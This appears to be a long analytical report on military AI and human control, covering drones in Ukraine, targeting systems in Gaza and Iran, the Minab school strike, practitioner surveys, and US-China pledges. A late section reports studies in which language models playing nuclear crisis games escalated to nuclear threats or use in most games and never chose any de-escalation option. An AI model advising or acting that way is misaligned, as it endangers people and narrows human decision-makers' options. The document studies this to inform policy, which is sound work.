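An army can also prepare for heavy jamming without delegating control to software. In 2024 Russia began using drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable as they fly, and Ukraine followed. The cable carries the video and commands, so there is no radio link to jam and the pilot keeps control until impact. Cables limit range and can snag or break, so both armies still want terminal guidance.

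### What Russia and Ukraine have fielded

The table gives approximate dates for the use of several weapons in Ukraine and the human role in each.

| Weapon | Side | In use from | Who selects the target | Can a person stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-2 long-range drone | Russia | 2022 | Planners enter coordinates before launch | Not after launch, in the basic version |
| Lancet attack drone | Russia | 2022 | An operator watching video, though some reports credit the software | Yes, while the link works |
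| Saker Scout | Ukraine | 2023 | An operator or, according to its maker, the software | Depends on the mode |
| Small drones with terminal guidance | Both | 2024, in growing numbers | A pilot marks it on video | Not once the link fails |
| V2U attack drone | Russia | 2025 | The software, according to Ukrainian military intelligence | Apparently not |

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists the Geran-2, Lancet and Saker Scout among AI-enabled systems already deployed. It describes the Lancet as a drone that identifies and crashes into targets independently, but says only that the drone "reportedly" has autonomous targeting. It also notes that such a weapon may switch, depending on the mission, between a mode in which a person authorizes the attack and one in which the AI carries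 it out.

The strongest claims about autonomous targeting come from people with an interest in making them. *New Scientist* reported in October 2023 that Saker, a Ukrainian company that sells drones, said its drones had attacked on a small scale with no human involvement. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself and carried a commercial computer module made by the American company Nvidia. Ukraine had captured examples to inspect, but it also wanted tighter sanctions on such parts. A recovered computer may show that a drone could run targeting software, but not how often Russian crews let it attack unaided.

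If both claims are true, Ukraine, the more democratic side, used fully autonomous attacks about two years before Russia's V2U appeared. Russia led in cable-guided drones, which keep the pilot in control. This doesn't fit well with Robert Work's forecast that authoritarian states would turn to automation because they distrust their people. Both armies seem to have used whatever guidance methods worked despite jamming.

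AI also supports decisions well away from the front line. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ukraine used MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence. The combined data helped Ukraine locate Russian troops and strike them at long range during the liberation of Kherson, with commanders deciding how to act on the information.

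### Russian doctrine

Perhaps the best-known Russian statement on AI is Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will be "the ruler of the world". Putin expressed an ambition to lead in the technology there, but did not say whether a person or a machine should decide to fire.

In 2022 the Russian defence ministry adopted a concept for developing and using AI weapons. Russian diplomats have said that people should remain responsible for such weapons but that each state should choose its own form of control. In their view, control could be indirect, through limits on the types of target and the area and duration of an attack, or through a way to switch the weapon off.

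Under this standard, an officer could send a drone to hunt for armoured vehicles in one valley for an hour and claim that it was under human control, even if nobody approved any of its attacks. Russian doctrine therefore permits delegating individual attacks to machines, but doesn't call for it. The American directive is similar in that respect, but it also requires senior review.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

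Israel's two best-known targeting systems in Gaza are the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender, which concerns people. Mishra and colleagues write that both process satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage.

Israel acknowledges using the Gospel, and its military said in November 2023 that the system helped it produce targets at a fast pace. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, had said earlier that year that Israel used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war the system produced 100 a day, about half of which Israel attacked. A proposal therefore did not automatically lead to a strike. But people had not necessarily judged the other half to be mistakes, because the air force may have run out of time or aircraft.

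Lavender is much more disputed. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Yuval Abraham, who published their accounts in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The officers said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. That check would miss almost every man Lavender had wrongly marked.

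The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently confirm that attacking each target would comply with international law and Israeli rules.

The dispute is partly about what to call the software, since a database that ranks people could fit both descriptions, and partly about how people used it. The military described what analysts must do and the officers described what they themselves did, so both accounts could be accurate. Six anonymous officers are a small sample, and some may have seen only the last of several checks. But a rule requiring an independent examination is poor evidence that one took place, and the military has not published review times that would refute the officers.

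One officer said he reviewed dozens of people a day, spending about 20 seconds on each. Even 60 reviews would take only 20 minutes, so on these figures he could have spent longer on each person. The number of targets therefore doesn't fully explain why the reviews were so short. Pressure from superiors, or a belief that the machine was accurate enough, may have mattered more than a lack of time.

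Israel could not have needed Lavender to match a similar Hamas system, because Hamas had none. A military may automate targeting just to strike more targets with the same staff, whatever its enemy does.

### American and Israeli strikes on Iran

The main American system in the 2026 war was Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage, and it grew into a platform for intelligence, targeting and command. According to Military Times, Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. The system used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. Lorber (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI-First Doctrine and Its Implications for Modern Warfare*, interprets the change as a shift from using AI as a limited aid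 to making it a foundation of the chain of command.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Small Wars Journal cites reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 4,000 targets in the first four days. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, and Israel struck thousands more. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the American campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

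*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. Support could mean anything from proposing a target to displaying it on a map, so this doesn't mean that Maven chose the targets.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in an interview quoted by Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, but that in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By his figures, each target in 2003 took 9 to 18 days of one person's time. If the planner in 2026 worked 12 hours a day without a break, each target took about five minutes.

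Sankar was promoting his company's product when he presented the figure as a success, and others presumably reviewed the planner's work. But cutting planning from days to minutes also removes many of the chances for someone to notice a mistake, unless the military deliberately restores them.

AI Frontiers reports that AI also helped Iranian forces track and target tankers and American helicopters. Recorded Future (2026), a cybersecurity company, found that Iranian officials publicly emphasized AI-enabled drones and missiles, but it warns that internet blackouts leave large gaps in what outsiders know. These claims don't show how much Iran delegated to AI.

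### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war in Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, but officials involved in it described their findings to Bloomberg, whose report the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

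The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, but by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites earlier reporting that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show a school.

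Staff fed the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes instead of hours. Some personnel at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why they expected this. It looks like automation bias, though people trusted the software to do a job that Palantir says was not its responsibility.

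The Pentagon had also cut most of its civilian protection staff, including Central Command's team, which went from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the error.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials who said the compound was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades. They said human reviewers would normally have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. On this account, AI might have prevented the deaths, because software could have compared old and new images or found the school's public listing.

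The two accounts are largely compatible. People supplied the bad information, and other people trusted software to catch it. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies. Minab suggests that a target can pass through many stages of human review without anyone checking the fact that matters. It is not good evidence that people choose targets better than machines.

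Militaries made such mistakes long before AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, says that civilian deaths often resulted from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in American operations in Somalia.

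United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target in Minab. In their view, formal approval was not enough to make a strike lawful, because the law also requires an effort to verify the target. They found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another in Lamerd were war crimes. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports 22 deaths in Lamerd.

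### When approval contains little judgment

The governments that carried out the strikes in Gaza and Iran both maintained that people made the decisions. If so, none of this targeting counts as delegation to AI, but the number of strikes doesn't show how much judgment went into each approval.

Suppose an army has 1,000 proposed targets and 20 reviewers who each work 12 hours. If one reviewer checks each target, each check gets 14.4 minutes. If three reviewers must check every target, each check gets 4.8 minutes. With only five reviewers and one check per target, each check gets 3.6 minutes. An outsider could not distinguish these cases by counting explosions, because there are 1,000 strikes in all three.

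Besides time, a reviewer needs information that does not come from the database used to propose the target, and enough authority to reject a target when commanders want 1,000 in a day. Twenty seconds is four times the legal minimum that ARI wants for autonomous attacks, but a reviewer who uses it only to check a target's sex cannot tell a militant from a civilian. In Minab, even an hour might not have helped a reviewer who had only the old images.

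A better test is how many of the machine's errors the reviewers catch. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong. Reviewers who approve everything let all 100 through, and the army can still say that a person approved each attack. Reviewers who reject 50 proposals at random catch only five errors on average, so rejections alone don't prove good judgment. If reviewers catch 80 of the errors, they prevent most of the wrong attacks, although 20 still go ahead.

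An army can apply this test only if it investigates its strikes and finds out which were mistakes. Lewis considers this check after the attack more important than whether a human or a machine made the decision. He adds that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind each target. If he is right, human approval in the Iran war may have worked much like a human veto, with attacks going ahead unless someone found a reason to object in the time available, even though the rules required a person to approve each one.

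### Why outsiders can rarely tell

The damage from a missile strike does not show whether an officer studied the target for an hour or clicked through a list. The best evidence of how targets were reviewed would be records of what reviewers saw, how long they looked and what they rejected. Militaries keep these records secret, partly for good reason, since an enemy could use them to learn how to hide.

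Even well-connected people have to guess whether a human made the final decision in the Minab strike. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the target. In October 2026, David Petraeus, a retired general who once commanded American forces in the region, said only that he "believes" a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, Newsmax reports.

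Public statements are weak evidence of how thorough human review is, because the people who make them have predictable interests. The US military said that humans make the final decisions, in a report listed by CSET's *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026), but a government would say the same whether reviews took two hours or 20 seconds.

### How rivals read these wars

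Chinese officials have drawn two different lessons from the Iran war. In March 2026, the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin called for human control when discussing American use of AI, including in operations against Venezuela and Iran. He also warned against letting AI influence war decisions excessively and giving algorithms power over life and death (China Daily, 2026). He portrayed the United States as coming close to delegating targeting to AI, although Washington says that people approved the strikes.

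Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, was more interested in how well the technology worked. In April 2026 he cited the use of AI for "intelligence fusion, decision support, target recognition" and combat in the war, according to Trivium China (2026). In September he wrote in the journal of China's internet regulator that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle" and had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, as The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports. His example was the AI-directed strikes on Iran. He concluded that the side whose algorithms detect and identify targets more accurately can gain the initiative, according to Dima's *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* (2026).

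Chen runs an intelligence and secret police ministry, not the armed forces, so his article is not a military plan. He listed military operations as one of six AI risks. The first was the threat to China's political security, Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. But the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, had reached a similar conclusion. It called the war a "turning point" and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster, Liu reports, because the war had shown AI's value in tasks from analyzing intelligence to assessing strikes.

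In the earlier model, Jiang's accusation would raise China's estimate of how likely the United States is to delegate. Chen's lesson raises the expected gain from automation itself, which can lead a state to automate regardless of what it believes about its rival. Neither Chen nor *PLA Daily* needed to claim that the Americans had removed people from decisions, because an officer could still approve every strike while using the detection and identification they admired.

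It is less clear that the Iran war showed an advantage worth copying. Sources cited by Axios said that by July the head of Central Command had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed. Feldstein thinks that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The United States might still have done worse without the software, and a war over Taiwan would depend much more on finding ships quickly. But a Chinese analyst could reasonably have concluded that hitting thousands of targets in a month is not enough to defeat a determined state.

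American concern about China's military technology had helped create the system that impressed Chen. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, told Democracy Now! that the Pentagon started the project as that concern was growing. Nine years later, Maven's use against Iran gave Chinese officials a reason to speed up their own programmes. An American planner could now cite the *PLA Daily* commentary as proof that China will let machines decide, even though the commentary praised a campaign in which, according to the Pentagon, people made every final decision.

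## Surveys of practitioners and crisis experiments

Wars show how far armies have let machines make decisions, but not what the people who run those armies expect of each other. Researchers can survey them to find out. A practitioner's view of what machines should decide may have little to do with their prediction of what a rival will let machines decide. For example, an American officer could insist that only people may order a nuclear launch and still be sure that Moscow will automate its own orders. Surveys don't show what happens when a machine advises someone or makes the decision itself. To study that, researchers have put cadets, members of parliament and language models into invented crises.

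### What practitioners would forbid

Between April and July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked 111 national security practitioners to choose which red lines, or firm prohibitions, they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). About 87 percent were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service.

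| Red line | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not autonomously control NC3 | 89% |
| AI must not autonomously start military actions that could trigger escalation between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorization | 56% |
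| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Support for a ban falls by 40 percentage points between nuclear use and lethal weapons in general. This roughly fits the earlier payoff example if practitioners think accidents would do the most harm in nuclear launch. The 44 percent who did not choose a ban on lethal autonomy didn't necessarily favour such weapons, since some may have had missile defence in mind or preferred a looser limit. When the same respondents ranked the risks of military AI, lethal systems acting without human authorization came second. Quite a few practitioners therefore seem to fear these weapons without wanting to forbid them, possibly because they doubt that a rival would obey the same rule, but the published results don't include their reasons.

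The sample is clearly skewed. IST invited 350 people through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered $150 to everyone who finished. All the respondents were based in the United States, and all saw the answer options in the same order. Sixteen answered in interviews, where they may have wanted to sound responsible. The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns against building superintelligent AI before scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely, funded the survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the sample probably contains too many people who already consider AI an important policy problem. This bias could hardly have produced the 96 percent alone, but it could easily have turned a minority into the 56 percent who would ban lethal autonomy.

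The answers may also be out of date. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), which announced the results, the lead author says that the survey closed before the recent incidents in which developers lost control of advanced models, and that these incidents would have influenced the results.

A smaller group of 42, mostly defence and weapons specialists, chose to answer further questions about nuclear weapons. Half found the integration of current or near-term AI into NC3 concerning, 21 percent saw it as positive, and the rest had neutral or mixed views. The group would trust AI with some protective functions but hardly at all with command authority. When they ranked the dangers, 62 percent put mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations in their top three, and the same percentage included automation bias under time pressure. Both are dangers of decision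 support, so the red line that 96 percent of the full sample endorsed would not address either.

### What practitioners expect of rivals

The published results do not show how likely respondents thought it was that China or Russia would let machines decide, though several questions covered related concerns. Among military risks, respondents ranked first the risk that AI would speed up operations beyond what human commanders can control, and third the risk that adversary AI would erode American technological superiority. They also worried about adversaries overwhelming American defences with autonomous swarms. But a rival can become technologically superior without delegating decisions to machines, and a respondent who ranks swarms as a grave risk may be thinking of how much damage they would do rather than how likely they are.

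Fifty-four percent of respondents said AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 percent said it would reduce it. Another 27 percent were unsure, and most of the remainder said it depended on factors such as how each side used AI and which had the advantage. Respondents could expect more escalation because of Chinese machines, American machines or misunderstanding, so this answer is little evidence of what they believe about Chinese delegation to machines. The same is true of an earlier survey that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, in which a large majority of 85 experts from around the world thought that emerging technologies such as AI raise the risk of unintended nuclear escalation.

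In the nuclear group, 72 percent were at least moderately concerned that competition over AI in NC3 would intensify an arms race. In written comments, some worried that a weaker state would build an AI version of the Soviet Perimeter system and that it would malfunction. These comments, though from only a few people, are the closest the survey comes to a forecast that another country will delegate. Like Horowitz's argument about North Korea, they concern states that fear they could not survive a first strike, not dictatorships in general.

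The answers on arms control are weak evidence of whether respondents expected China to cheat. In the full sample, 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 10 percent did not and 17 percent were uncertain. Someone who was certain that China would secretly break any agreement would have little reason to want one, so most respondents probably weren't certain. Supporters may still have thought cheating fairly likely, because an agreement can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. Several of those who gave other answers doubted that governments could enforce such agreements.

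IST could have asked directly for a forecast, since it asked the same people for numerical estimates of when AI would match human intelligence and how likely it was to escape human control. To test the American claim about authoritarian rivals, a question would have to specify the decision, the step and a date, such as the chance that by 2030 the Chinese navy will let drones attack crewed ships without anyone approving each attack. Researchers would also have to ask the same question about the American navy, and put both questions to Chinese experts. If each group gave the other country 60 percent and its own 20 percent, at least one group would be badly wrong about the other, and comparing the error with a threshold like the one in the payoff example would show whether it was large enough to change what a government does. The forecasts would be difficult to score, though, because the level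 of autonomy would still be hard to observe.

### Cadets and wrong advice

The nuclear specialists worried that a person would accept bad advice from a machine, and that danger is easier to test. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public sample came from a 2022 survey in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and included only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

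Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft obscured and 10 or 7 seconds for each. In each round they gave an answer, then most of the time received advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their answer or change it.

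In the five easier rounds, a careful participant could always check the advice against the picture. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and background in AI, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. Cadets also sensibly changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested. Whether the adviser was human made little difference to them, and the public barely responded to either factor.

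The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public, which is barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so some of the public's apparent automation bias may have been sensible. But the gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training explains it, but say they cannot prove this.

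Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures look doubtful as a measure of distrust, because the comparison seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about 44 percent of them, so there should be about 520 rounds with advice, and the comparison contains 516. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Only about half of the advice was correct, so the figure would also mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of good advice, which is hard to believe. The figures for wrong advice don't have this problem, because nobody can switch to an answer they have already given.

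People sometimes ignore machines that are right. Kahn and colleagues write that the combat system on the *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it and shot the plane down.

The cadets' low error rate probably doesn't carry over to a targeting cell. They formed their own view before seeing the AI's output, whereas software such as Maven proposes a target and the reviewer reacts to it. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more of these errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If so, the better a targeting system becomes, the less likely its users are to notice when it fails. An army could at least copy the experiment's order for some targets and have a reviewer identify the object in a picture before seeing the software's label.

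Commanders can also cause the problem by themselves. If standing orders require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, even well-trained, unbiased officers will pass on its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues think this is closer to what happened with Lavender in Gaza. They think early reports that reviewers had only seconds per target were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected how much uncertainty its commanders would accept.

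### Threats that a machine would carry out

A government might also want to hand a decision to a machine to make its threats more believable. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. A leader who has given the decision to a machine has less opportunity to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether handing over the decision makes a threat more effective, using two samples of the British public (800 people in September 2023 and about 1,060 in February 2024) and 117 members of the British parliament in October 2024.

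In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. All participants first read a vague version of the warning, then one in which he promises to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of such an attack. In the human version of this explicit threat, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order, and in the first study the text added that he would make the final decision. In the automated version, the agencies confirm that Russia has switched on an AI system that will launch if its sensors detect a NATO attack. Each member of the public read one of the two versions, and the members of parliament read both in random order. The table compares the two explicit threats.

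| | British public, first study | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Willingness to cross the line | 20% strongly opposed with automation, 10.9% without | About 9 points less support with automation |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher with automation | 1.6 points higher, not statistically significant |

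The automated version in the first study stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the second study because a real system might include an override. The public still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

The politicians' answers are harder to explain, because they were less willing to defy the automated threat than the human one but did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. The effect is small, at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and the tests appear to be one-sided,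 which makes it easier for a difference in the expected direction to count as significant. Making the threat explicit mattered more to them than automating it. Their average estimate that Russia would use a nuclear weapon was 34.3 percent after the vague warning, 38.5 percent after the human threat and 39.1 percent after the automated one.

If automated threats do work, a state could gain from automating its launch orders even if it were certain that no rival would do so. The payoff example left out this motive, which would also make a rival's claim to have automated weak evidence that it had. In the experiment, intelligence agencies confirmed that the automation was real, but a real government could claim to have automated a launch order while keeping a person in charge, and gain some of the benefit without the risk of accidents from automation.

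Schwartz and Horowitz found that explicit nuclear threats made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Whether a person or a machine would carry out the threat made no significant difference. In this scenario, as in the Cold War, people seem to have reacted much more to the rival's weapons than to who controlled them. Schwartz and Horowitz don't report whether participants thought Britain should automate in response.

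### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also run crisis simulations with language models in place of people. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), a wargaming group at Stanford University's Hoover Institution tested Meta's Llama-2 Chat and earlier versions of ChatGPT and Claude in 2024. The resulting paper, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, reported that all the models tended to escalate and that a few games ended in nuclear use. Those models are now several generations old.

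In February 2026 Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a larger study of newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, whose capabilities Payne (2026) calls "Cold War-ish" in *Shall we play a game?*. The 21 games were about border disputes, scarce resources and regime survival. On each turn, a model chose from a ladder of actions that ran from surrender and diplomatic protest to full strategic nuclear war. The games lasted 329 turns in all, about 16 each, and the models wrote some 780,000 words of reasoning.

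News reports said that 95 percent of the games went nuclear, but they define this differently. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) counts games in which models threatened nuclear strikes. Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026) counts games in which a model used at least one tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon. Payne's summary, as quoted by Axios, says that tactical weapons were used in "almost all games". A longer extract in the blog post *It's so over* adds that three quarters of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear use, against the rival's homeland and main forces. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75 percent for tactical use, but seems to have mistaken Payne's figure for strategic threats for this one.

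With 21 games, 95 percent must mean 20. The university and Tech Newsday could both be right, because a model that fires a nuclear weapon will usually also make a nuclear threat in the same game. The most cautious reading is that models threatened nuclear strikes in 20 games and, by Payne's account, used battlefield weapons in nearly as many. None of these accounts reports that 95 percent of the games ended in all-out nuclear war.

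The share of games that include a nuclear threat also sounds more alarming than the share of decisions that do. If each turn carries a 17 percent chance that either side will make a nuclear threat, about 95 percent of 16-turn games will include at least one. The models in the study may well have made threats in far more than 17 percent of turns, but the headline figure can't show whether they did.

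The models' reluctance to give way is more informative. The ladder included eight ways to de-escalate, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model used any of them in 21 games. Axios also reports that models de-escalated 25 percent of the time after an opponent used nuclear weapons. The two findings are consistent only if "de-escalated" in the Axios figure means choosing a less violent action than before, without conceding anything. Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

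The models played differently. According to Live Science, GPT-5.2 was passive at first and tried to limit casualties, which its opponents learned to exploit by escalating, but it became ruthless when it faced a deadline. Gemini seemed to cultivate a reputation for unpredictability so that opponents would avoid provoking it. The effect of the deadline resembles the earlier model of repeated dealings, in which restraint depends on expecting future dealings. It also suggests that a game's setup can matter as much as which model plays it. A known last turn gives players a reason to strike that most real crises do not.

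Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games that offer a rough human comparison with the models. Teams of military officers, officials and academics found that they could hack an opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the teams with this ability launched a nuclear attack. These games differed from Payne's in their crises, choices and number of turns, so the results can't be compared directly. A proper comparison would require human teams to play Payne's scenarios with the same escalation ladder.

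### Why the games matter if no government would delegate

An obvious objection to Payne's games is that no government would let a language model decide whether to start a nuclear war. Nearly all of IST's respondents would forbid it, and the nuclear powers have mostly ruled it out in public statements. The models in the games also had no generals, diplomats or voters to restrain them. As a forecast of what would happen if a state let software order a launch, the games describe an arrangement that probably nobody intends to build.

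The usual reply is that a model can influence a crisis without deciding anything. *It's so over* makes this argument and predicts that AI will certainly play some role in nuclear decision-making, even if no country officially hands over control. The American use of Claude in the Iran war and the PLA's purchase requests suggest that governments are already moving in this direction. A model whose advice never includes a concession could narrow a leader's options even though the leader keeps full authority to decide.

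How dangerous this is depends on whether people would notice bad advice. The West Point results are somewhat reassuring, but only for rounds in which the cadets could check the AI's answer against a picture. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of that test because one identifying feature was hidden and nobody could verify the advice. A warning of an imminent strike by the other side is much more like the harder rounds. One of IST's nuclear specialists likewise wrote that operators using generative AI would have "no reliable way" to confirm that its input was accurate before a decision under extreme time pressure.

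The reply is also incomplete, because Payne's models made the decisions themselves rather than advising a human. A president might discount an aggressive recommendation or consult a second model, or an aide might discard the recommendation before the president saw it. Testing this would require a further experiment in which officials make the decisions and some of them receive a model's advice. Researchers could also ask participants what they thought was advising the other side. If two governments each consult software that predicts the worst from the opponent, they could escalate to war even with people approving every step.

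## US and Chinese statements on human control, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024, the United States and China promised each other that a person would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A government can make that promise and still let software shape nearly everything it knows about a crisis. Two years later, an American official said the two countries had agreed at a meeting to a much broader promise covering every kind of major military operation, but China's account of the meeting is vaguer. How much either promise restrains the two countries depends on a few words that change from one version to the next.

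### From the Western pledges to Lima

The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 committed the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Earlier that year, the United States, Britain and France had made almost the same commitment in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The word "informing" makes the commitment demanding, because it also covers the work of the radar operators and analysts whose reports a president relies on. Britain separately promised to keep "human political control" of its weapons, which suggests that the human should be a political leader, not just any officer with a launch key.

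In May 2024, Paul Dean of the State Department publicly invited China and Russia to say the same. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva that month to discuss AI but issued no joint statement.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, as quoted in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2024). It was the first such declaration by the two countries, and China's official account included the same commitment. The leaders also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but this doesn't commit either country to anything specific.

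The Lima wording is narrower than the Western wording because it covers the decision but not the work of informing it or carrying it out. A missile warning system with no officer monitoring it would violate the 2022 American pledge but not the Lima statement.

Five weeks later Congress put a different part of the promise into law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, which it lists as the functioning of the weapons, the checks that a message really comes from the command authorities, and "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. The section therefore protects the stages after the decision, which the Lima statement left out, but does not specifically address the warning that comes before it. Unlike a summit statement, which a president can abandon alone, the section can be repealed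 only by Congress. But it is a statement of policy, and "should not compromise" leaves the Pentagon plenty of room to judge what counts as a compromise.

### The Washington dialogue

Donald Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026 and announced AI agreements about communication, not control. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, the leaders agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold a China-US AI Dialogue about risks and benefits. The White House described the same outcomes but called the technology "super intelligence", or SI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use this term.

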